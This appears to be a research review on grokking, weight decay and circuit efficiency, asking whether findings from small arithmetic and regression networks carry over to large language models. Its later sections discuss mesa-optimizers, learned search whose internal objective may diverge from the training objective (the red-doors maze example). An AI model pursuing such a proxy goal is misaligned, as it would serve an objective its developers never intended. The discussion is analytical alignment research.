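The constants for memorization differ from the earlier ones because this fit leaves out models with f below 0.22. For division modulo 113, the pair gives roughly these times:

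| Parameters | Share of capacity, f | Epochs to memorize | Epochs to generalize |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 120,000 | 0.46 | 3,600 | 220 |
| 250,000 | 0.22 | 90 | 98 |
| 400,000 | 0.14 | 25 | 58 |

A larger prime means more training examples, which raises f and slows memorization at every model size. A bigger model helps only up to a point, because the memorization formula never goes below 2.94 epochs while the generalization formula keeps falling. The two curves no longer meet above a prime of about 168, or about 14,000 training examples, so Song and Ye predicted that no model of any size would grok consistently above that prime.

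The range of model sizes that grokked consistently was narrower at larger primes. At 193, 197 and 199, no tested size had a positive delay in all ten seeds. But five sizes did at 173, 181 and 191, which are also above the predicted limit.

Even at the prime 197, eight of the ten seeds at one width still had delays of one or two epochs. The boundary depends on the number of seeds because it requires a delay in every seed. Using five seeds instead of ten changed the classification of 76 of the 1,736 combinations of prime and width.

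The exact limit of 168 is poorly supported because the curves separate at f ≈ 0.07, well below the range of the second fit. Using the first memorization formula in the same calculation lowers the limit to about 117, but Song and Ye observed consistent grokking at every prime they tested from 127 to 139. The direction of the prediction is better supported. When they cut the training share for the prime 197 from half of the table to 40%, 30% or 25%, consistent grokking returned, and it began in smaller models as the share fell. This agrees with the older finding that grokking occurs only when training data is scarce.

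### Changing the weight decay

The crossing predicted the start of grokking much less accurately when Song and Ye varied weight decay. They tried seven strengths from 0 to 3 at each of six primes, and could locate both the crossing and the start of grokking in only 19 of the 42 combinations. Grokking typically began at about 37% of the predicted size. Adding the crossing to a prediction based on the prime and weight decay did not detectably improve it. Two of the 19 combinations had zero weight decay, so these transformers could also generalize late without it.

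A separate comparison at modulus 113 measured how weight decay affects generalization time. The time was proportional to λ^(−0.51), where λ is the strength of the decay, so doubling λ shortened it by about 30%. Under the 1/(ηλ) law that Kim and Pracher found on smaller tasks, doubling λ would have halved it.

One possible explanation is normalization, which weakens the link between the size of the weights and the size of the output. In a small two-layer network, Song and Ye found an exponent of −0.94 without normalization and −0.45 with full normalization. They did not remove normalization from the transformers, so the explanation is untested there. It matters for extrapolating to large language models because they also use normalization.

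### From 12,000 to 50 million parameters

The widest range of sizes comes from Ootani (2026), in *Small Enough to Know Everything*, who trained transformers with 12,000, 1 million and 50 million parameters on tables of about 100 sums modulo 10. Every model had the same learning rate and up to 15,000 epochs. A run counted as grokking once test accuracy reached 70% at two evaluations in a row. For plain addition, these are the numbers of successful runs out of 12:

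| Parameters | Decay 0.01 | Decay 0.1 | Decay 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12,000 | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| 1 million | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| 50 million | 1 | 12 | 12 |

At a capacity of 0.785 bits per parameter, even the smallest of the three models could store its training answers more than thirty times over. All three still generalized with enough weight decay, which is good evidence that spare capacity alone doesn't keep a model from generalizing.

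The larger models were slower, however. On a version of the addition task in which each symbol meant the same number in both positions, the median time to generalize at a decay of 0.1 was 700 epochs for the smallest model, 900 for the middle one and 2,300 for the largest. When Ootani changed the code so that some symbols stood for different numbers in the two positions, the larger models did even worse. At a moderate level of mismatch, 7 of 12 runs succeeded with 12,000 parameters, 2 with 1 million and none with 50 million.

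A learning rate chosen for the smallest model may not suit one 4,000 times as large. Ootani checked this on the mismatched task by retraining the largest model at two lower learning rates and, separately, with three times the budget. At most one run in 12 succeeded in each case. A poor learning rate is therefore a less likely explanation for those failures, but the check doesn't show how long the large model would take on the easy version at its best learning rate. Song and Ye's widest models also slowed down when the learning rate stayed fixed. Ootani's larger models were also deeper, going from 2 to 12 layers, and in the grammar experiments the deepest networks rarely learned the hierarchical rule.

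In the earlier study of 12,000-parameter models, Ootani also found that strong weight decay prevented generalization. The success rate rose from 20% without weight decay to 27% at a decay of 0.01 and 90% at 0.1, then fell to 0% at 1. The newer paper reports no such drop at high decay and attributes the difference to the earlier training setup. But its strongest decay was 0.3, so it did not test the decay of 1 at which the earlier models failed.

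### More data helps more than more width

*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* compares the effects of size, data and weight decay within a single experiment. Its 384 configurations were simple networks with two hidden layers and 100,000 to 960,000 parameters, learning modular addition or division. In 297 runs, test accuracy passed 95% within 150,000 steps, and for these the time T to reach it followed roughly

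T ∝ H^(−0.27) · D^(−2.04) · η^(−0.50) · λ^(−0.64)

where H is the width, D the share of the table used for training, η the learning rate and λ the weight decay. Doubling the data cuts the time to about a quarter. Doubling the decay shortens it by 36% and doubling the width by 17%. Since the computation per step grows roughly with the square of the width, a network twice as wide uses about 3.3 times as much computing in total, even though it needs fewer steps.

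This formula describes the total time to generalize, not the wait after memorization. The 297 runs include some with almost no delay, because the experiment used up to 97% of the table for training. The width exponent is also uncertain, with a standard error of 0.10 and an estimate based on only three widths. Increasing the width from 512 to 16,384 would make generalization 2.5 times as fast by the central estimate, and 1.3 to 5 times as fast within two standard errors. Ootani's larger models generalized more slowly, so even the direction of the effect may depend on the training setup.

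### When training stops too early

All these studies stop training at a fixed point, so they can't distinguish a model that would have generalized later from one that never would. This probably affected Ootani's runs with the weakest weight decay. With a learning rate of 0.003 and a decay of 0.01, weight decay alone takes about 33,000 steps to shrink the weights to 37% of their size. If the model trained on 70 to 80 sums in batches of 16, its 15,000 epochs came to about 75,000 steps, enough for the weights to shrink by that factor a little over twice. At a decay of 0.1, the same number of steps is enough for more than twenty such reductions. Ootani also considers the training limit a plausible reason for the failures at 0.01, so the drop from ten successes to one may mean that larger models are slower to generalize rather than unable to.

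*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* reports experiments that held a network's weight norm at a fixed multiple ρ of the value at which it normally groks. The time to generalize grew in proportion to e^(7.5ρ), so raising ρ from 0.85 to 1.15 made it about 9.5 times as long. The networks still generalized at the higher norms, but a shorter experiment would have recorded these runs as failures. Layer normalization, which is common in transformers, altered this effect.

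*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* claims that a weight decay below about 1 suppresses generalization however long training lasts. Fewer than 60% of runs generalized at a decay of 0.1, but training stopped after 150,000 steps, so the others might have generalized later. The paper's repeat runs also contradict a strict boundary, since one configuration with a decay of 0.1 generalized in all five seeds, after about 13,000 steps on average.

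Song and Ye excluded 1,076 of 4,400 random-label runs because these had not reached 99% accuracy after 5,000 epochs, so their data omit the slowest memorization. When they later allowed more time, two runs at f ≈ 0.49 took 10,416 and 11,724 epochs, about four times as long as their first formula predicts. At f ≈ 0.56 and 0.60, no runs finished within 30,000 epochs. Memorizing with little spare capacity is therefore even slower than the formula predicts, which strengthens their explanation of immediate generalization.

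### What would it take to extrapolate to billions of parameters?

All of these size comparisons except the film reviews used arithmetic or similarly small tasks. The two-hop experiment, in which larger networks needed fewer steps, used invented facts. Going from 50 million parameters to OLMoE's 7 billion is a 140-fold increase, but the training data changes far more.

The formulas for memorization time were fitted to models that could store all their data, so they don't cover pretraining runs where the model can't. At a generous 2 bits per parameter, OLMoE could store about 14 billion bits, and its dataset has roughly 3.9 trillion tokens. If the model had to memorize only one bit per token, the total would be about 280 times its capacity. A language model with billions of parameters can be far too small to memorize its corpus and still have ample room for any particular set of facts or problems.

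Learning other material at the same time could also change how a model learns a rule. Huang and colleagues mixed 3,000 modular additions with 3,000 to 6,000 subtractions that had random answers. With the subtractions included, the model had to be about 1,570 times as large to generalize well on the additions. They suggest that the model first needs more capacity than the random answers take up. But doubling the number of random answers hardly changed the required size, which would be surprising if capacity were the obstacle. They also increased depth along with width and reported only the best of three runs for each setting.

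A useful test would mix the same rule-based task into ordinary text for models from millions to billions of parameters, and repeat its examples often enough for each model to memorize them. The experimenter would have to tune the learning rate for each model size, vary the amount of data, and record runs that end before the model generalizes as unfinished. A matched set of examples with random answers would show how long each model takes to memorize under the same conditions. The experimenter would also have to scale up the task, since Ootani acknowledges scaling up only the model. Natural tasks would be harder to test, and Song and Ye still regard defining and measuring generalization time on them as a major project for future work.

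## How much of the circuit-efficiency account applies to large language models?

The circuit-efficiency account may apply to narrow parts of what a large language model learns, such as tasks with an exact rule whose examples recur many times in the training text. It explains much less about ordinary pretraining, where a model sees most of its text about once. Memorizing old passages then does little to lower the loss on the next batch, and training therefore favors general rules with or without weight decay.

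If weight decay favors whichever circuit performs a task with smaller weights, and general algorithms are more compact than tables of memorized answers, then training should push large models toward general algorithms even when they have plenty of room to memorize.

### From compact rules to learned search

This inference bears on an argument in alignment research about models that search. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, define an optimizer as a system that internally searches possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. They call a trained network that does this a mesa-optimizer, and worry that its objective may differ from the training objective. For example, if every door in the training mazes is red, a network rewarded for reaching doors may learn to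 seek red things, and will then go to the wrong objects in mazes where the doors are blue.

One reason Hubinger and colleagues expect such networks is compression. A network can solve a maze by storing every turn or by storing a method for finding paths. Suppose each junction has two ways forward, so storing the right turn takes one bit, and a path-finding program takes 2,000 bits. For one maze with 50 junctions, the list of turns takes only 50 bits. For 100 such mazes, the list takes 5,000 bits and the program still takes 2,000. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that even a single maze could be enough if it is very long and training strongly favors short descriptions.

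Proposed sources of pressure toward simplicity include limited capacity, explicit penalties such as weight decay, and built-in tendencies of the architecture. Limited capacity matters less as models grow, so the argument for a model with spare parameters depends on the other two. Circuit efficiency seems to provide the necessary pressure, because weight decay acts on models of any size.

But weight decay penalizes the size of weights, not the length of their description. A single weight of 20 takes a few bits to describe and has a squared norm of 400. A random pattern of 100 weights, each +1 or −1, takes 100 bits and has a squared norm of 100. A penalty on squared weights can therefore favor the longer description. Hubinger and colleagues also say it is unclear how far realistic training methods select for mesa-optimizers.

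### Do a table and a rule both fit the text?

In modular addition, the table and the rule can both bring the training loss close to zero. In text they can't, because the next word is rarely certain. Scaling laws, which predict a model's loss from its size and its data, include a term for this uncertainty. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, start from the widely used Chinchilla law:

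L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, a and b are fitted constants. E is a floor that remains no matter how large the model and dataset become.

A general predictor can't get below that floor on average, but a model that has memorized a passage can, because it has stored which word comes next. On repeated text, memorizing therefore gives a lower training loss than the best general rule, so the two no longer fit the data equally well, and weight decay is not the only reason for training to favor one over the other.

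This means the strength of the weight decay can determine whether a language model stores repeated passages, whereas in arithmetic it cancels out of the comparison between memorizing and generalizing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that storing some repeated passages lowers the average loss by 0.1 and adds 100 units of squared norm. In the loss formula of Varma and colleagues, the extra penalty is half the decay strength times 100. At a strength of 0.001 the penalty is 0.05, so storing the passages lowers the total loss. At 0.01 the penalty is 0.5, so storing them raises it.

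When a model sees each text only once, memorizing passages does not lower its training loss, so the loss alone pushes the model to generalize. The loss alone had the same effect in the arithmetic networks of Huang and colleagues that were too small to memorize their training sums.

Huang and colleagues also varied the width of the network. With 2,600 training sums, final accuracy on new sums first rose with width, fell to zero at widths of 24 to 40, and then rose again. They explain this by saying that medium-sized networks can store all the sums, and that storing them is more efficient for these networks than using the rule. In the largest networks, they say, the two methods are about equally efficient, so the networks partly generalize.

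A large language model is like the smallest of these networks when it is learning its whole corpus, but like the largest when it is learning a few thousand examples that recur throughout the corpus. The account is therefore more plausible for a single task within pretraining than for pretraining as a whole.

### One set of weights for many tasks

A language model uses the same weights for arithmetic, grammar and facts, so the weight norm a circuit adds depends on what else the model has learned. This sharing could reduce the norm that general rules add. In the earlier invented example, the rule required 400 units of squared norm, which was less than the table required once there were more than 800 examples. If weights already maintained for other tasks supply three-quarters of that norm, the rule adds only 100 units, which is less than the table requires above 200 examples.

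Sharing can also hinder generalization. When Huang and colleagues mixed additions with subtractions that had random answers, a network had to be vastly larger to generalize on the additions. Pretraining also mixes facts that a model must memorize with skills that follow rules, so they compare this result with emergent abilities, which appear in large language models but not small ones.

Huang and colleagues also split each feed-forward layer, the part of a transformer that processes each position separately, into two sections. One handled only the additions and the other only the subtractions, which had random answers. Networks then generalized on the additions at a much smaller size. Huang and colleagues take this as support for their view that a network needs spare capacity beyond what it uses to memorize the random answers. But the split added no parameters, so the result is at least as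 much evidence of interference between the tasks.

The size of both effects in language models is unknown, because no study here measures how much parameter norm a model needs for a stored answer and for a competing rule. Random answers are also an extreme case, since real facts often have some regularity that a model can exploit, such as a name that hints at a nationality.

### When the general solution comes first

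Circuit efficiency explains delayed generalization only if the network memorizes its training data before it learns the general rule. Some transformers learn in the reverse order. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied networks that learn a general method and then replace it with one fitted to their training tasks.

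Each prompt in their experiment contains up to 16 pairs. The first item of a pair is a list of eight numbers, and the second is a weighted sum of those numbers plus noise. The eight weights are the task. They stay the same throughout a prompt, and the network has to infer them from the earlier pairs. During training, the experimenters draw each prompt's task from a fixed set of M tasks.

A network can solve this in two ways. Ridge regression, a standard statistical method, estimates the weights from the pairs alone and works for any task. The specialized method assumes that the task is one of the M known ones and averages them, giving each a share proportional to

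exp(−(squared error on the earlier pairs) / 2σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise, 0.125. If one task's total squared error is larger than another's by 1, its share is smaller by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. The specialized method is more accurate on the training tasks and worse on new ones.

The researchers trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters. The networks ended up close to the specialized method when M was 128 or less, and close to ridge regression, the general method, when M was 362 or more. For M between 16 and 128, the networks approached the general method and then moved away from it, as their loss on new tasks first fell toward that of ridge regression and later rose.

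Carroll and colleagues explain the reversal by a changing balance between accuracy and complexity. They borrow a formula from Bayesian statistics, in which the cost of a solution after *n* samples is approximately

*n* · loss + complexity · ln *n*

Suppose the general method's loss is 0.01 higher than the specialized method's and its complexity is 20 lower. After 1,000 samples, the higher loss counts 10 against it and the lower complexity counts 138 in its favor, so the general method is preferred. After 100,000 samples, the higher loss counts 1,000 against it and the lower complexity only 230 in its favor, so the specialized method is preferred.

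The complexity measure reflects how much the loss rises when the weights change slightly. In trained networks, the estimated complexity of the specialized solution rose with M and overtook that of ridge regression at about the point where the reversal began, as the explanation predicts. But the formula describes Bayesian inference rather than gradient descent, and it implies that the specialized solution should always replace ridge regression eventually. Carroll and colleagues don't know why networks with many training tasks keep using ridge regression.

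These results are consistent with circuit efficiency, which concerns solutions that fit the training data equally well. But they undermine the broader inference, because a more accurate specialized solution can displace a general one. There are many opportunities for this in language. For example, a model that has learned to form past tenses with "-ed" lowers its loss further by storing "went" and "sang". The high task diversity of web text may protect general methods, but we can't infer from the threshold in this experiment how much diversity a language model would need.

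### Repetition and time

Weight decay has enough time to act in a long pretraining run. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) describes a decay of 0.1 as a kind of default for language models. With a learning rate of 0.0003, chosen here for illustration, decay alone would shrink the weights to 37% of their size in about 33,000 steps, and OLMoE trained for more than a million steps.

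Repetition is the scarcer condition in language model pretraining. The two-hop network went through its facts more than 1,100 times before it generalized, while OLMoE went through its dataset 1.3 times. Some text recurs within a corpus, including famous quotations, licenses and simple sums, but a model sees the average passage far less often than a network sees the entries in an arithmetic table.

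Zhu and colleagues suggest that grokking is rarely seen in large language models because large datasets and several kinds of regularization make them generalize quickly. They conjecture that grokking is still present and that using less data and slowing the training would reveal it. Their one-layer transformer's accuracy on new film reviews stayed at chance until about step 350,000, then rose to 87%. On Yelp reviews, generalization was delayed when they trained on a tenth of the dataset, but not when they used all of its roughly 350,000 reviews.

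These experiments show that more data can remove a delay, but Zhu and colleagues created that delay with enlarged starting weights, so the results don't show that ordinary training has a hidden delay. Their case study on instruction tuning is limited in the same way, because they trained another one-layer network from scratch on a single task about medical papers, which is very different from tuning a pretrained language model.

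### Many passes with strong weight decay

The account is most likely to apply when a large model makes many passes over a small corpus with strong weight decay. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens of web text. The largest had seven parameters per token.

With the usual decay of 0.1, too many passes made the validation loss (the loss on held-out text) rise while the training loss kept falling. The 1.4-billion-parameter model also did worse than the one with 600 million. When the researchers tuned weight decay along with the learning rate and the number of passes, larger models did better every time:

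| Parameters | Best weight decay | Best number of passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 150 million | 0.8 | 16 |
| 300 million | 1.6 | 16 |
| 600 million | 3.2 | 8 |
| 1.4 billion | 3.2 | 8 |

According to the fitted curve, the validation loss fell from about 3.78 for the smallest model to 3.47 for the largest. Strong weight decay therefore lets a model with far more parameters than it needs generalize well from limited text, as we would expect from the circuit-efficiency account.

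The settings also show that the default decay could do little in runs this short. One pass took about 760 steps. In the best 300-million-parameter run with a decay of 0.1, decay alone would have shrunk the weights by only about a quarter. In the best run with a decay of 1.6, it would have multiplied them by 0.37 about 29 times.

But the learning curves don't look like a switch from memorizing to generalizing. With strong weight decay, the training and validation losses fell together, slowly at first and quickly near the end. The decay may have kept the model from memorizing in the first place, which is how textbooks have long described the effect of regularization.

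More passes didn't help, either. The search for the best settings compared each candidate with one that had twice as many passes, so at the chosen decay, the smaller models did no better with 32 passes than with 16. If the models were slowly replacing stored text with rules, we might expect longer training to help. But the search never went beyond 64 passes, so it can't rule out a change after several hundred.

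Kim and colleagues also averaged the predictions of separately trained models. They estimated that averaging an unlimited number of 300-million-parameter models would give a loss of 3.34, compared with 3.43 for a single model of unlimited size. The members of the best ensembles were generally trained with half as much weight decay and twice as many passes over the data as the best single model, so each was more overfitted. Evidently, even well-tuned weight decay doesn't lead a single model to the best predictions the data allow.

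Lovelace and colleagues measured overfitting across hundreds of runs with 15 million to 1 billion parameters and up to 16 passes. The simplest version of their law adds a penalty for repetition to the Chinchilla formula:

P · R · N/U

R is the number of passes after the first, N is the number of parameters, U is the number of unique training tokens, and P is a fitted constant. For a model with 250 million parameters trained for 16 passes over 100 million unique tokens, the penalty is 37.5P. Doubling the model's size doubles the penalty.

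Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut P by about 70%. For a corpus of 250 million tokens and a fixed computing budget, the law recommended 3 billion parameters and two passes with the weaker decay, and 1 billion parameters and six passes with the stronger one. The second model did better, with a perplexity of 20.3 against 23.1. (Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.)

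When models saw each text only once, the stronger weight decay raised the loss at every amount of compute. Across four strengths from 0.1 to 3.0, increasing the decay steadily reduced overfitting but raised the single-pass loss. This would be expected if decay worsens the fit in exchange for a smaller weight norm. If decay only selected between circuits that fit equally well, it would not raise the single-pass loss. P also stayed above zero, so larger models still overfitted more, even under strong decay.

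*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) also finds that training with more repetition needs more weight decay, up to 1.6 for a model with 30 million parameters. It finds that small models need the largest increase, whereas Kim and colleagues found that large models need the most decay. However, Kim and colleagues used the same 200 million tokens for every model size, while *Bridging* compared sizes at fixed numbers of tokens per parameter.

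All three studies measure models' loss on held-out text. None tests whether the same model contains both a stored answer and a rule, so the studies support the prediction that weight decay reduces memorization, but they don't show that one circuit replaces another.

### The case that the account carries over

The strongest argument for applying the account to large models is based on a single recurring task, such as multiplying small numbers. Web text contains the same products many times. Each product has one correct answer, so the model can bring its loss on them close to zero by either memorizing a table or learning a rule. It has enough capacity for either, and weight decay acts throughout training. All the account's conditions could therefore hold for this task, even though the model trains on the corpus as a whole only about once.

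Weight decay also weakens stored answers in a second way, regardless of how much norm they need. It shrinks the contribution of old updates unless new ones renew it. On the timescale of 33,000 steps calculated above, an update from 100,000 steps ago keeps about 5% of its size. Every relevant passage can renew a general rule, but a stored passage needs another copy of itself, or something close to it. Han and colleagues cite work by Bordt and colleagues in which weight decay increased the forgetting of benchmark questions that had leaked into the training data. However, forgetting doesn't create a rule, and text that recurs often can stay in memory.

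Han and colleagues add evidence that weight decay affects more than the loss. They pretrained models with up to 4 billion parameters using different amounts of weight decay, then fine-tuned them on other tasks. For a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 140 tokens per parameter, a decay of 0.1 gave the lowest validation loss, but 0.3 gave the best results after fine-tuning on reasoning problems. Larger decay also reduced overfitting and made information in the hidden states easier to extract with a linear classifier. These models may have learned more reusable features, but the experiments don't identify any algorithm that replaced a memorized lookup table.

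### The case that it doesn't

The best evidence against applying the account to large language models is that weight decay seems to affect ordinary pretraining mainly by changing the size of the training steps. If decay matters because it penalizes inefficient circuits, removing it should change what the model learns even when the experimenter corrects for step size. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) made that correction in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*.

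They define the effective learning rate of a weight matrix W as

η / ‖W‖

where η is the learning rate and ‖W‖ is the norm of the matrix. A learning rate of 0.001 on a matrix of norm 10 has the same effective rate as 0.002 on a matrix of norm 20. In each case, the step is equally large relative to the weights. By keeping the norm down, weight decay raises the effective rate.

The researchers trained one model with a weight decay of 0.1 and another with none, adjusting only the second model's learning rate so that its effective learning rate matched the first's at every step. The two loss curves differed by 0.0048 on average, less than the difference of 0.011 to 0.016 that came from changing the random starting weights or the data order in one typical configuration. Without the learning rate adjustment, removing weight decay changed the loss curve substantially.

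The effective learning rate may also explain the late drop in loss that Kim and colleagues saw. Liu and colleagues found that it can cause a run with a controlled norm to start out behind and overtake later, and they reproduced the effect by setting the norm directly. However, they didn't test the many-pass runs of Kim and colleagues.

Models with different circuits can have nearly the same average loss. If two models' losses differed by 2 on one token in 500, their average losses would differ by only 0.004. The close match also depends on the architecture. In related tests that set the norm directly, removing one normalization step from attention and fixing the scale of the others raised the average difference to 0.018. The experiment also compares training loss, which is a poor guide to loss on new text when the data repeat many times. For single-pass pretraining, though, the experiment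 leaves little difference in overall loss for a preference between circuits to explain.

### A general rule need not search

Even if weight decay did push a large model from a lookup table to a general rule, the rule might not involve search. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of tic-tac-toe, where a few simple rules are enough for perfect play. Mazes also have a general rule of this kind. If all the walls connect to the outer boundary, you can reach the exit by keeping your right hand on the wall, without comparing any routes.

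The general circuits found in grokked networks don't search in this sense either. The two-hop circuit looks up one fact and then another. The trigonometric rule for modular addition scores all 113 possible answers, but so does any classifier with 113 categories, and Hubinger and colleagues say that image classifiers are not in general optimizers. They also concede that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, which makes borderline cases hard to settle.

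Compression can favor search when no short rule gives the answer directly, as in chess. But search takes many sequential steps, and an ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers to carry them out. Hubinger and colleagues expect pressure for short descriptions to favor search and pressure for fast computation to work against it. They add that search is easier for a system that can save and recall intermediate results. A language model can do this by writing out its reasoning, so whether it searches may depend more on that than on weight decay.

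Their case for learned search has another strand, which doesn't rely on compression at all. In a simple model, training has a total amount of effort P to spend on N different kinds of situation. It can spend f(x) of this on learning to do an amount *x* of search whenever a situation arises, and divide the rest among the situations. The best *x* maximizes

(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 and learning to do 20 units of search uses 300 of it. With 10 kinds of situation, each kind gets 100 units without search and 70 + 20 = 90 with it, so search is worse. With 100 kinds, each gets 10 units without search and 7 + 20 = 27 with it, so search is better. A diverse environment could therefore favor search even in a model trained without weight decay. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions.

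Training also has to be able to reach such a solution. Gradient descent builds a circuit through small changes that mostly lower the loss, and a half-built search procedure may not lower it. Circuit efficiency helps to explain which of two working circuits will grow once both exist, but not whether training will build a search procedure.
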